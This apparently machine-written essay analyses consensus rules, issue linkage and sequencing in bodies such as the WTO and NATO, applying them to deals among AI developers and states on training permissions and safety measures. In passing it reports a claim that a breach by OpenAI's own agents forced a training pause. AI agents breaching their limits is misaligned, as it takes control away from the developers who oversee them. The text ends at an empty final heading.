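# Linking and Ordering Decisions in Consensus Bodies and in Agreements Among AI Developers and States

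## Consensus and what happens when a body does not agree

Many international bodies, including the World Trade Organization (WTO) and NATO, decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no member formally objects. A body with several questions to decide can settle them one at a time, in an order its members choose (sequencing), or combine them into a package deal that members accept or reject as a whole. Linkage is the general term for making agreement on one question depend on agreement on another.

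In one recurring kind of package, members renew or expand a valuable but dangerous capability and adopt a reduction or safeguard in the same decision. A fisheries commission might reopen a stock and put inspectors on the boats. Nuclear powers might replace old missiles while cutting their number. Companies and governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), where the capability is training very large models and the safeguards are caps, tests and inspections. Whether bundling leads to safety measures being adopted or bargained away depends first on how consensus works and what happens when a body fails to reach it.

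### No formal objection

A footnote in the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty, gives the usual definition of consensus, under which members have decided by consensus if nobody present at the meeting formally objects. Silence therefore counts as consent, and a government can put its reservations on the record and still let a decision through. France did so at the UN Commission on International Trade Law, according to the commission's note on its practice (UNCITRAL, 2007). The French delegation did not oppose sending a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly, but it asked that the report include in full its view that the text had shortcomings.

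Unanimity by recorded vote requires more than consensus. Gallis (2003), in *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, a briefing for the US Congress, takes it to require a stated vote in favour from every member. UNCITRAL's note has a looser version, in which nobody votes against but some may abstain. Under either definition governments must record a position, which they don't have to do at NATO because it holds no votes. When the allies decided in 1999 to go to war over Kosovo, every government knew that Greece was deeply uncomfortable, but Greece chose not to object and the decision stood. If all nineteen members had been required to vote in favour, Greece's discomfort might well have stopped it.

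Most UN bodies can fall back on majority voting, under which the minority loses. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the General Assembly adopts about 80% of its resolutions by consensus, but any delegation can ask for a vote, and the Assembly must then hold one. An objection there ends the consensus, but the proposal can still pass by vote. At NATO, and in practice at the WTO, an objection blocks the proposal, at least in that forum. This veto power matters far more for bargaining than whether members formally vote.

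The WTO is unusual because its treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, though members have hardly ever held one. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, finds few examples besides the accession of Ecuador. Australia argues that, because the treaty allows a vote, the veto rests on habit rather than law. The African, Caribbean and Pacific states reply that the habit has become the rule after three-quarters of a century.

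Consensus also differs from parallel action, in which parties act alike without a joint decision. Three fishing states may each cut their catch in the same year because each has noticed that fish are getting scarce or has been watching the other two. No state proposed a text or could have blocked one, and any of the three can return to full fishing next season without breaking a promise. A consensus decision produces a common text, binding or not, to which members can hold one another.

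### Why members put up with the veto

Bodies of states seek consensus mainly because nobody can enforce a decision on a state that never wanted it. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of how states reach consensus in the European Union and elsewhere, starts from this familiar premise of international relations. A majority can adopt a text over a government's objection, but it still needs that government to act on it. Van den Bossche argues that in trade, a minority is unlikely to comply when a majority has overridden its vital interests. The UN guide notes that Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a state that did not vote for one has little reason to carry it out. Even where the rules permit a vote, governments often keep negotiating until all of them can accept the result. EU governments frequently do this when a qualified majority, a weighted majority short of unanimity, would be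 enough.

The argument is plausible, but both Van den Bossche and the UN guide base it on reasoning and experience, not compliance figures. UNCITRAL's note repeats the complaint that consensus texts settle at the "lowest common denominator" of what the participants want. Another possible explanation, then, is that states keep to these texts because they require so little.

The other reason for requiring consensus is legitimacy. Before the Kosovo war Russia had signalled that it would veto a UN resolution, and the allies concluded that the consent of nineteen governments would supply some of the legitimacy that the UN could not. Officials who took part told Gallis that getting everyone's consent mattered more than acting quickly, even though it delayed the operation by days while civilians were dying. The benefit is political rather than legal, since adopting a decision by consensus makes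 it no more or less binding than adopting it by vote, according to UNCITRAL's note. Small states also value consensus because it gives them equal power to block decisions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank weight influence by quota, but at the WTO the poorest member can stop a decision just as the richest can, and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states value the WTO for this.

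The drawback of consensus is that any member can block a decision for any reason. In February 2024, 126 WTO members asked to add an agreement on making investment easier to the organization's rulebook. It would have bound only the states that joined it. India refused because of grievances about other negotiations, and South Africa and Türkiye later refused too. In April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, proposed for the 86th time that the WTO start filling the empty seats on its Appellate Body, which hears final appeals in trade disputes. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had the previous 85 times.

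A veto can be even more valuable late in a negotiation. Touval (1989), in *Multilateral Negotiation*, describes how Romania, Malta and Turkey withheld consent from the finished text of the 1975 Helsinki accords on European security until the other governments accepted proposals the three had been pressing. With 35 governments waiting to close the conference, each holdout could ask for a lot. UNCITRAL's note mentions the remedy of making consensus the preferred method but not the only one, since otherwise any one participant can "hold the others to ransom".

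That remedy is hard to adopt once a body has started without it. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, finds that an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only when every member has accepted it, so any member can block the loss of its own veto. Naidu writes for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, many of which defend the present rule, but the treaty text is clear on this point. Much of the reform discussion has therefore focused on softening the practice. In June 2026, for example, Switzerland suggested an understanding that members would not block a decision that neither affects their interests nor places obligations on them.

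### The reversion outcome

The reversion outcome is what holds if the body decides nothing. It is not always the present state of affairs, because a permission can lapse or a budget can run out while the members are still arguing.

The idea comes from work on local budgets by two political economists. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, studied an authority that alone can put a proposal to the voters, and Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, called the fallback the "reversion point". The fallback affects how large a budget voters will accept. Suppose a voter would like a school budget of 100 and minds a miss equally in either direction. If a no vote means a budget of zero, the voter will prefer any proposal below 200 to refusing. If a no vote means 80, the same voter, facing the same official, will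 reject anything above 120.

Oregon's school budget votes came close to this experiment. Before 1987, a school district that lost its budget vote fell back to a budget that was often very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

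Those were majority votes. Under consensus, the same test applies to every member separately. A member lets a proposal *x* pass only if its value to that member, *u*(*x*), is at least the value of the reversion, *u*(*r*). The difference between the two is what the member would lose by objecting. The others will doubt a threat to object from a member that would lose a lot, but a member that is nearly as well off without a deal can hold out for better terms because the others know it would lose little. For example, a government that is content with an empty Appellate Body loses nothing by keeping it empty. Members with identical vetoes can therefore have very unequal bargaining power.

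Members can also change the reversion, as NATO members did in their 2003 dispute over defending Turkey. The United States, preparing to invade Iraq, asked the alliance to plan Turkey's defence against an Iraqi attack. NATO's secretary general used the silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a government objects in writing by a deadline. France, Germany and Belgium all objected, which in NATO's main council meant no planning. The United States then asked for the matter to go to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France had no seat. Germany was willing to help Turkey and dropped its opposition, Belgium gave way once it was alone, and radar aircraft and Patriot missiles went to Turkey. France had not been persuaded, but its objection in the council no longer blocked the planning.

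Some WTO members are attempting a similar move. The United States has proposed that willing states conclude agreements outside the organization, try them out, and keep them outside if a non-party later blocks their addition to the WTO. This would weaken the veto, because the willing states could go ahead anyway.

This gives states a reason to be careful about what they concede. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) models governments that worry that a costly policy change will leave them worse off if cooperation later breaks down, and so weaken their bargaining position. In the model, uncertainty about this effect impedes deep cooperation. Rules can also change what happens when members do not agree. Under reverse consensus, for example, a measure stands unless every member agrees to stop it.

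### Two proposals that fail separately

The need for consensus arises in AI because each developer, and each state, fears slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published by Axios in the summer of 2026, reported this fear among frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on risks losing to them commercially. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies endorsed that view in a petition that July. American officials, for their part, worry about ceding the lead to China. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everybody slowed. It isn't clear that AI developers and states are in one. A developer that would gladly slow down once it was sure of the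 others mainly needs assurance, whereas one that would cheat even then has to face inspection and penalties. Developers may also sometimes slow down alone despite the fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a breach by the company's own agents had forced it to pause training. But no majority of states can order the rest to practise pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, and a government can only give orders to companies within its jurisdiction. A joint limit therefore needs the assent of everyone whose refusal would undo it, much as a decision in a consensus body does.

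Suppose three members, A, B and C, which could be states or companies, decide by consensus on two proposals. Permission for very large training runs will lapse unless proposal K renews it. Proposal S adopts a safety reduction. The table shows what each proposal is worth to each member, compared with having neither.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: renew permission for large training runs | +4 | +3 | −2 | +5 |
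| S: adopt the safety reduction | −2 | −1 | +5 | +2 |
| Neither (the reversion outcome) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Adding them up assumes a point is worth the same to all three members. A positive total means only that the winners together gain more than the losers lose.

If the body considers K by itself, A and B favour it, but C objects because it would end up two points worse off than with no decision. If the body considers S by itself, only C favours it, and A and B object. Both proposals fail, everyone ends at zero, and the members forgo a total gain of five from K and two from S. This assumes that a member objects to whatever leaves it worse off, which is a simplification but has some support. *Levels of Linkage* finds that negotiators, who carry instructions from the ministry in charge of each file, seldom accept a single agreement that goes against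 those instructions.

Under majority voting, K would pass by two to one and S would fail by two to one, so the body would renew the training runs and reject the safety measure. The veto protects C from that result, but it also lets A and B stop S. C's power to object to K gives it leverage only if the permission lapses when the members fail to agree. Switzerland's proposed understanding at the WTO would not change the outcome here, because it is aimed at members who block measures that do not affect them, and every objector in the table stands to lose from the measure it opposes.

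The table leaves out the disadvantages of objecting. Gallis observes that the silence procedure works better when only one government would have to write the letter, because that government may keep quiet to avoid standing alone. C is alone in opposing K, while A and B both oppose S. If the embarrassment of objecting, or pressure from the other two, would be worse for C than losing two points, C will stay silent, K will pass and S will still fail. The United States has been isolated in this way 86 times at the WTO without giving in, but a small state or a young company might give in.

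## Linkage: why a package can pass when its parts fail

A, B and C can escape their deadlock by deciding K and S together. A gains four points from renewing permission for large training runs and loses two from the safety reduction, so it ends up two points better off than with no deal. B gains three and loses one, a net gain of two. C loses two and gains five, a net gain of three. No member has a reason to object, so the package passes, and together the members gain the seven points they gave up by deciding separately.

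A still dislikes the safety reduction and C still dislikes the training runs, but each gets something it values more than what it gives up. This is ordinary trade. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) uses the economic theory of exchange to consider how linking issues could help nations reach more agreements that benefit all of them.

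### What the package needs

For a package, the test that each member *i* applies becomes

*u*ᵢ(K) + *u*ᵢ(S) ≥ 0.

A package with a large total value for the group can still fail if it leaves one member worse off. Suppose C valued S at one point instead of five. The package would still be worth three points overall, but C would lose one point and object. Jepsen's Danish article on deadlock in the UN climate talks, *Klimaforhandlinger, hårdknuder og koblinger med andre emner*, applies the same test to all 194 parties, each of which has a veto.

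The parties to a successful package therefore usually value the issues differently. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls this an "offsetting distributional pattern".

Members who give the issues equal weight can sometimes trade too, if present policy is closer to what one of them wants on the first issue and to what the other wants on the second. In *Entangling Alliances*, Musgrave (2010) models a president whose proposals can be vetoed by either a legislature or a foreign government. Policy on each issue lies on a line from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0 on both issues, the legislature wants 1 on both, and the president wants one half on both. Present policy is at three-quarters on the first issue and one-quarter on the second. Any change on one issue alone moves policy away from what one of the veto holders wants, so it is blocked.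 If the president proposes one half on both issues together, the straight-line distance between policy and each veto holder's ideal falls from about 0.79 to about 0.71, and both accept.

The result depends on how the players combine their distances from what they want on the two issues. If they use straight-line distance, a small improvement matters more to a player on the issue where it is doing worse. If they added the two distances together instead, neither would gain from the package.

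The other condition is that members can't take the package apart after the vote. A would like to keep K and drop S, which would give it four points instead of two. B would get three instead of two, and C would be left with a loss of two. If C expects this, it will treat the package as K alone and object at the start. C, in turn, would like to keep S and drop K, which would give it five points instead of three. Putting K and S in one text isn't enough if members can later repeal or ignore half of it. Members could guard against this by, for example, making the permission void if anyone repeals the reduction.

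### Trades, threats and other kinds of linkage

Tollison and Willett observed that most well-publicized cases of linkage seemed to come from countries trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one area into others. They thought mutual gain was an additional reason for linkage. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defines linkage as a state making its action on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour in a different area, which covers both motives.

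A threat works by making the reversion outcome worse. Suppose A already shares security research worth three points to C, and threatens to stop unless C lets K pass alone. C would rather lose two points from K than three from losing the research, so it does not object. K then passes without S, leaving C worse off than before the threat, whereas the package of K and S would have left it better off.

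Threats can also support agreements that everyone wants. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that players can punish cheating on one issue by ending cooperation on another. For example, two governments might have a fishing deal and a pollution deal. A government would gain four points by cheating on fishing but lose ten if that deal collapsed. It would gain five by cheating on pollution and lose only three if that deal collapsed, so the pollution deal fails without linkage. If cheating on either deal ends both, a government that cheats on both gains nine and loses thirteen, so both deals hold. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating "slack enforcement power". In that model, linking helps even more when the issues are substitutes, meaning that losing one agreement makes the other more valuable. The effect reverses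 when they are complements.

Some issues affect each other in substance whether or not negotiators link them. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, gives the example of countries that agree to cut tariffs but can still protect their industries with trade barriers the deal leaves out. Negotiating tariffs alone then makes little sense, and the value of a package is not the sum of the values of its parts. The same could happen with K and S. If the safety reduction were a cap on the size of training runs, permission for large runs would be worth less than four points to A once the cap was in force.

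Which issues belong together also depends on what people know. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), Haas argued that states redefine issues and link them differently as their knowledge and objectives change. He thought the negotiators of the Law of the Sea, the UN treaty on the oceans, had packaged their issues too early. A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), quotes his complaint that the issues were "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water" and flatly rejects it. The complaint is less persuasive where ships, fishing fleets and drilling rigs compete for the same stretch of sea.

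A side payment compensates a member for accepting a decision that would otherwise leave it worse off. If C valued S at only one point, A could pay C one and a half points out of its own gain of two, and both would end up half a point better off. Linkage is the next best option when governments won't pay. Conconi notes that cash deals with differences between countries more efficiently than linkage does, but governments seldom use it to settle international disputes.

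Vote trading spreads the exchange over separate decisions. C might stay silent on K in March because A and B have promised to stay silent on S in June. The members would gain the same as from the package, but C would have to rely on a promise for three months. Under majority voting, two members can also trade votes at the expense of a third, who could veto the trade under consensus.

These categories can be hard to apply because the same agreement can be a trade or a threat, depending on what would have happened without it. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports to the United States by linking the restrictions to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Musgrave describes this as forcing Tokyo to accept an unpalatable deal, but in his model nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. If the alternative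 was continued occupation, Japan traded limits on textiles for territory. But if Japan had good reason to expect Okinawa back anyway, Nixon was threatening to withhold something it already counted on.

Nixon did not always use this sort of leverage when he had it. Taiwan's textile exports posed a similar threat to the American industry, and Washington had similar security leverage over Taiwan, but Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, resisted all pressure to link textiles to security.

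### Why linkage can backfire

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when negotiators add or remove issues and parties. Adding an issue can make agreement possible, but it can also benefit only one side or destroy an agreement that was already possible. Suppose negotiators add to the package of K and S a third proposal that gives A and C three points each but takes four from B. The proposal has a positive total, but it turns B's gain of two from the original package into a loss of two, so B uses its veto under consensus to block all three proposals. Adding parties can also prevent an agreement, because each new party has a veto.

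Linkage also gives members reasons to be dishonest. Jepsen (2013), in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, a dissertation on the climate talks, sets out the pessimists' case that linkage leads parties to withhold information, cycle issues and take negotiations hostage. C gains five points from S, but if it says so, A and B may ask for more in return, so C does better to claim that S barely makes up for K. A has reason to exaggerate how much it loses from S. If both go too far, the members may abandon a package that would have benefited all of them.

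Hostage-taking is when a member tries to get something elsewhere by blocking a decision it could accept. India's refusal of the WTO investment agreement over grievances about other negotiations comes close to this. Linkage can also do damage when nobody acts strategically, because a genuine deadlock on one issue can hold up everything else in the package.

Packages are also hard to put together inside a government, because negotiators take instructions from separate ministries. The officials responsible for S in A's government would see only the loss of two points, so someone senior enough to care about both issues would have to overrule them.

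### Requiring agreements to span several issues

So far A, B and C could block a decision but not walk away. In practice states can often stay out of an agreement and still benefit from it. Some reformers want to prevent this by making cooperation on one issue a condition of cooperation on another. For example, a country that won't cut pollution couldn't join the trade deal. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), Conconi and Perroni modelled such a requirement and found that it could help, harm or make no difference.

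In Conconi's model, countries trade with one another and share pollution across borders. They first form binding agreements through proposals and counterproposals. They then set their policies, cooperating with fellow members of an agreement and pursuing their own interests towards everyone else. An arrangement survives only if no group of countries can profitably object to it, and an objection counts only if it would itself survive further objections. This requirement therefore affects both a country's decision to leave and how the others can respond.

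These invented figures show how this works for one country. Trade with the others is worth five points to it. When the stakes are small, cutting its pollution costs it two points, and cleaner air is worth three if everyone takes part and two if the others go ahead without it. When the stakes are large, cutting its pollution costs it eight points, and cleaner air is worth nine if everyone takes part and seven if the others go ahead without it.

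| Value to one country | Stays in both agreements | Leaves the pollution deal, no requirement | Leaves, with the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Large stakes | 5 + 9 − 8 = 6 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 7 = 7 |

When the stakes are small, the other countries still find it worthwhile to cut pollution after one country leaves. Unless countries must make the cuts in order to trade, the one that leaves can therefore save the cost of the cuts, breathe the cleaner air and keep trading. The requirement means it would lose its trade by leaving, so it stays.

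When the stakes are large, the others would abandon the pollution deal if one country left, because it would no longer be worthwhile for them. That prospect is enough to keep the country in. But under the requirement, the others can't drop the pollution deal without also giving up trade among themselves, so they keep it. The requirement was meant to punish free-riders, but here it lets a country leave and still get most of the clean air without contributing.

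Conconi concludes that linking agreements is more likely to help with relatively small environmental problems and may hinder efforts on climate change. For large problems, she suggests, it may be better to forbid trade sanctions against countries that stay out of the environmental agreement. Her conclusions come from theory, not measured costs, and depend on how other countries would respond if one left. They still give reason not to assume that the most serious risks need the broadest packages.

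The countries would also have to agree to the requirement. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* models that choice as a unanimous vote among identical countries. One of the two issues is a public good such as cleaner air, which outsiders enjoy too. The other is something like joint research, whose benefits members can at least partly keep to themselves. Linking them may bring more countries into the environmental agreement, since those outside it would lose the benefits of the research, but it may reduce the number that cooperate on research. A country in the model votes for linkage only if the worst it could get with linkage is better than the best it could get without. Few governments would be that cautious, but any that already benefits from a separate agreement has a reason to keep it separate.

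### Alliances, farm trade and climate talks

It is hard to test whether linkage produces agreement because collections of treaties leave out failed negotiations. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined a database of alliance treaties with original data on failed alliance negotiations in Europe. He then matched negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones that did not. According to his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, an offer to add trade raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points from 1860 to 1945.

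That is a large effect, but it comes from few cases. The full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed, and only twelve of them included a trade offer. Historians may also have missed some offers in talks that came to nothing. Allowing for this reduces the effect to 23 points at most. Matching can't rule out that diplomats offered trade mainly when they already sensed a deal was close.

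The result is reversed for earlier years. Between 1815 and 1859, trade offers were associated with a 51-point fall in the probability of agreement, though the sample is too small to put much confidence in the number. One explanation is that European governments didn't yet see trade agreements as valuable, and many suspected that free trade mainly served Britain. Such deals became a normal part of diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a trade treaty in 1860. If this explanation is right, adding an issue helps only when the other side wants what is offered.

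The dissertation also looked at whether linked alliances lasted. It studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that recently fought a war and are risky allies because they are so vulnerable to invasion. Buffer states in alliances with trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies less often broke the terms opportunistically. Trade may have made the promises more credible, but allies who already trusted each other may also have been more willing to trade.

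Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Agriculture is one of the hardest sectors to open because farmers resist and nobody else has much reason to fight them. Davis found that Japan and Europe were more likely to liberalize agriculture when a negotiation formally linked farm issues to industrial ones. Industrial exporters then lobbied for a deal because they stood to gain from it. The institution made the link credible, which is the second condition that K and S need. Because the United States was a party to every negotiation, the result may partly reflect the size of the American market.

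The climate talks are closer to a consensus body deciding on safety measures. Jepsen's dissertation traced 25 linkages through the three rounds that produced the UN Framework Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord, and compared the combinations of conditions under which they worked. Linkage made package deals possible only where there were potential gains to share, as well as leadership and legitimacy. Even then, it burdened the negotiations unnecessarily. Jepsen (2011), an earlier article in *Fra konflikt til kompromis*, found that linkage in recent rounds had contributed to agreement on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance but had done less for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

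This last finding matters most for packages like K and S. Linkage helped least with emission cuts, the measure that would reduce the danger directly. Poast and Davis show that linkage can make a deal more likely, but a deal can pass with a weak safety measure in it.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Governments sometimes carry out nearly everything in a package. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes how leaders of the main industrial powers met in Bonn when the world economy was in trouble. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, while the Germans and others complained about how much oil the United States imported. In the deal, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of German national product, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth in Japan. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift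 price controls on American oil by the end of 1980.

Putnam found that the governments fulfilled nearly all their pledges. In each capital, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Schmidt acted reluctant in public but privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure against the finance ministry. American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Carter's political aides kept resisting the decontrol of oil prices after the summit, and he didn't decide on it until April 1979. Prices were to reach world levels by October 1981, some months later than he had promised and safely after the presidential election.

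Bonn is a favourable case, and Putnam chose it as the clearest example of a summit that left everyone happier. He acknowledges that it is hard to prove what the governments would have done otherwise, and economists have since argued about whether the policies were wise. But his account suggests checking for disagreement within any member that seems to lose from part of a package. If A's own safety officials want S, A is divided in a way that the two-point loss doesn't show, and the package gives those officials an argument to use at home. If nobody in A wants S, A will have a strong incentive to neglect it once it has K.

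## Sequencing: who moves first and who can back out

Whether A can get its training runs and then neglect the safety reduction depends on timing. A consensus body can set three different orders, which people often confuse: the order in which delegates discuss issues, the order in which members make binding decisions, and the order in which members' obligations fall due.

Suppose delegates discuss K on Monday and S on Tuesday, then adopt both in one decision on Friday. The discussions bind nobody, since Touval describes negotiators at that stage as trying out packages and reaching tentative, conditional understandings that they can still withdraw. On Friday all three members commit themselves at the same moment, but permission for large training runs starts on Saturday, while A and B have a year to carry out the safety reduction. C therefore bears the burden of K from Saturday and has to trust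 A and B for a year.

### Working backwards

If the members decide K and S separately and each decision is binding, the order of the decisions can cause both to fail. Game theorists analyse such a sequence by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first.

Suppose the members decide K first and it passes. A and B will then keep K even if they object to S. A would lose two points from S and B would lose one, so both object. That leaves C with K alone and a loss of two points. C can foresee this, so it objects to K.

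If the members passed S first, C would have its five points and no reason to accept a loss of two from K, so it would object to K. That would leave A two points down and B one point down. A and B foresee this and object to S. In either order everyone ends at zero, although all three would prefer having both proposals to having neither.

C could promise beforehand to let K through if S passes. In this simple version the promise is worthless, because C would gain two points by breaking it and face no consequences. The same applies to Friday's package. Once A has K, it has no reason to give up two points on S a year later unless breaking its word has consequences.

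### When members will meet again

One such penalty is losing K in future rounds. Suppose the permission expires after one round, perhaps a year, unless the members renew it by consensus. In each round, C lets K pass, and A and B are then supposed to carry out S. If either fails to, C refuses K in every later round.

Breaking the promise saves A two points now. From the next round on, it loses the two points a round that the whole package is worth to it. To compare the two, give the next round a weight *d* between 0 and 1. The weight is lower if A is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Two points in the next round are then worth 2*d* today, two points in the round after that are worth 2*d*², and so on. The whole series adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so A honours S if

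2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2,

which means *d* must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the future losses are worth one point, then a half, then a quarter, and together they equal the two points A would save. B saves only one point by cheating and also stands to lose two points a round. Its condition is 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, so it needs a *d* of only one third.

C's threat is partly believable, because K without S leaves C worse off anyway. It is harder to believe that C would refuse for ever. The package is worth three points a round to C, so C will be tempted to accept if A apologises and offers to start again. If A expects C to relent after two rounds, it honours S only when *d* is at least about 0.62. If A expects C to relent after one round, it cheats at any *d* below 1, because the two points it saves now are worth more to it than the two it loses later.

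Slow detection also weakens the threat. If C discovers a breach one round late, A saves two points in each of two rounds before it loses anything, and *d* must be at least about 0.71 for the threat to work. Inspectors who can't physically stop a breach are still useful if they report it quickly.

The threat also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. A has nothing to lose by cheating in that round, so C refuses K in it. A then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so C never agrees to K. The threat is also weaker if K gives A a lasting benefit. One permitted training run might produce a model that A can use for years, and C can't take it back by refusing the next run. If A lost only half a point a round from refusal instead of two, *d* would have to be at least 0.8.

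### Protecting whoever goes first

Members who can't rely on future rounds can try to make K and S take effect together. A treaty can do this by not applying until every state whose participation matters has ratified it. No government then has to act alone, but any one of them can delay the treaty for the rest by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, needs ratification by 44 named states and still isn't in force thirty years later. Parties can also make conditional commitments without a treaty, promising to act if specified others do, and some AI developers have done so.

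Members that start on the same date may also finish years apart, because a government can grant a permission in a day but needs years to dismantle missiles or build an inspection system. The members could hold back K until A and B have completed S, but then A and B would have to trust C.

Another remedy is to divide the exchange into small reciprocal steps. Suppose A would suffer 0.6 points of embarrassment each time it broke a promise. A would still break a promise to carry out all of S, because it loses two points by doing so. If the members split K and S into quarters, A loses only half a point by carrying out each quarter of S, so it would keep its promise. C lets through a quarter of the training runs, A and B carry out a quarter of the reduction, and they repeat this three more times. C never risks more than half a point. Without the embarrassment, or some other reason to keep going,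 A would skip the last quarter and the whole exchange would unravel as before.

In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union took large reciprocal steps without a treaty. President George H. W. Bush announced in September that he would withdraw American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching Soviet measures about a week later. Both governments moved quickly, but they had not agreed to inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not carried out everything it had promised.

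Reciprocity is harder with many members. Touval notes that a concession to one participant may do nothing for the others, or even harm them, so it's unclear who owes what in return. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the issues were so complex that negotiators were sometimes unaware of concessions they had received. Some exchanges also can't be divided into smaller ones, since half a training run, for example, may not produce a model that is half as useful.

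Members can also put up deposits. If A deposits slightly more than two points with a third party, and B slightly more than one, each would lose more by neglecting S than by carrying it out. If both neglected it anyway and C received the deposits, C would gain about three points, more than covering its loss of two from K. The third party must be able to release the money without the members' consensus, because A would veto the loss of its deposit.

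Governments used a guarantee of this kind to end the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. Once Algeria, the mediator, certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank could release the money. Each side could see that the other's part was ready before giving up its own. This worked because a departure is easy to verify, but A and C might argue for months over whether A had carried out a safety reduction.

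### One package for world trade

Trade negotiators have tried both separate deals and a single package. When the Tokyo Round ended in 1979, governments could choose which of several new codes to sign, and most developing countries stayed out of most of them. The Uruguay Round, which opened in 1986, instead treated almost everything as a "single undertaking". Developing countries accepted rules on services and intellectual property, while richer countries agreed to bring farm trade under stronger rules and phase out their textile and clothing quotas. Governments signed the package in 1994, and it took effect at the start of 1995, along with the WTO.

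The United States and the European Community also made refusal worse for other governments by planning to leave the old trade agreement, the GATT, once they had joined the new organization. A government that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Many developing countries may have judged the package worse than the existing rules but better than exclusion, so their signatures don't prove that every member gained.

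The single undertaking joined the decisions, but the obligations had different deadlines. Most of the intellectual property rules applied to developing countries from 2000. Importing countries had until 2005 to bring textiles under normal trade rules, and could leave 49% of the trade, by 1990 volume, until the last day. They ended the quotas on time, but within a year the United States and the European Union had negotiated new limits on some Chinese clothing.

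WTO members used a single undertaking again for the Doha Round, launched in 2001. Talks broke down in Geneva in July 2008. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, said that positions had converged on eighteen of the twenty topics on his list and that ministers had failed on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs when farm imports surged. The United States and India couldn't agree on how large a surge should trigger it, so members reached no deal on the other eighteen topics either. In 2011 ministers acknowledged that the round was at an impasse.

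Two rounds are too few to show whether a single undertaking helps. The Doha Round had more members than the Uruguay Round, and China, India and Brazil were much stronger than they had been in the 1980s. The most important difference is probably the reversion outcome. A government that rejected the Doha package kept everything it had won in the Uruguay Round, because nobody was threatening to abandon the WTO.

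Members then agreed separately on the parts they could settle, as the Doha mandate allowed. At Bali in 2013 they concluded an agreement to simplify customs procedures. In July 2014 India withheld consent to the legal step that would add the agreement to the rulebook, because it wanted firmer protection for its public food stocks. India got a clearer assurance that November, and the agreement took effect in 2017. At Nairobi in 2015, members agreed to end export subsidies for farm goods.

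In 2022, WTO members banned subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks. They left for later talks the wider subsidies that keep too many boats at sea. The agreement took effect in September 2025 and will end after four years if members haven't agreed on comprehensive rules, unless they decide otherwise. Without that deadline, governments satisfied with the 2022 bans would have had little reason to return to talks on the wider subsidies.

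These partial deals were gains after years of deadlock, but each removed something that members could have traded for concessions elsewhere. Once exporters had simpler customs rules, for example, their governments no longer had that reason to give ground on agriculture.

### The Conference on Disarmament

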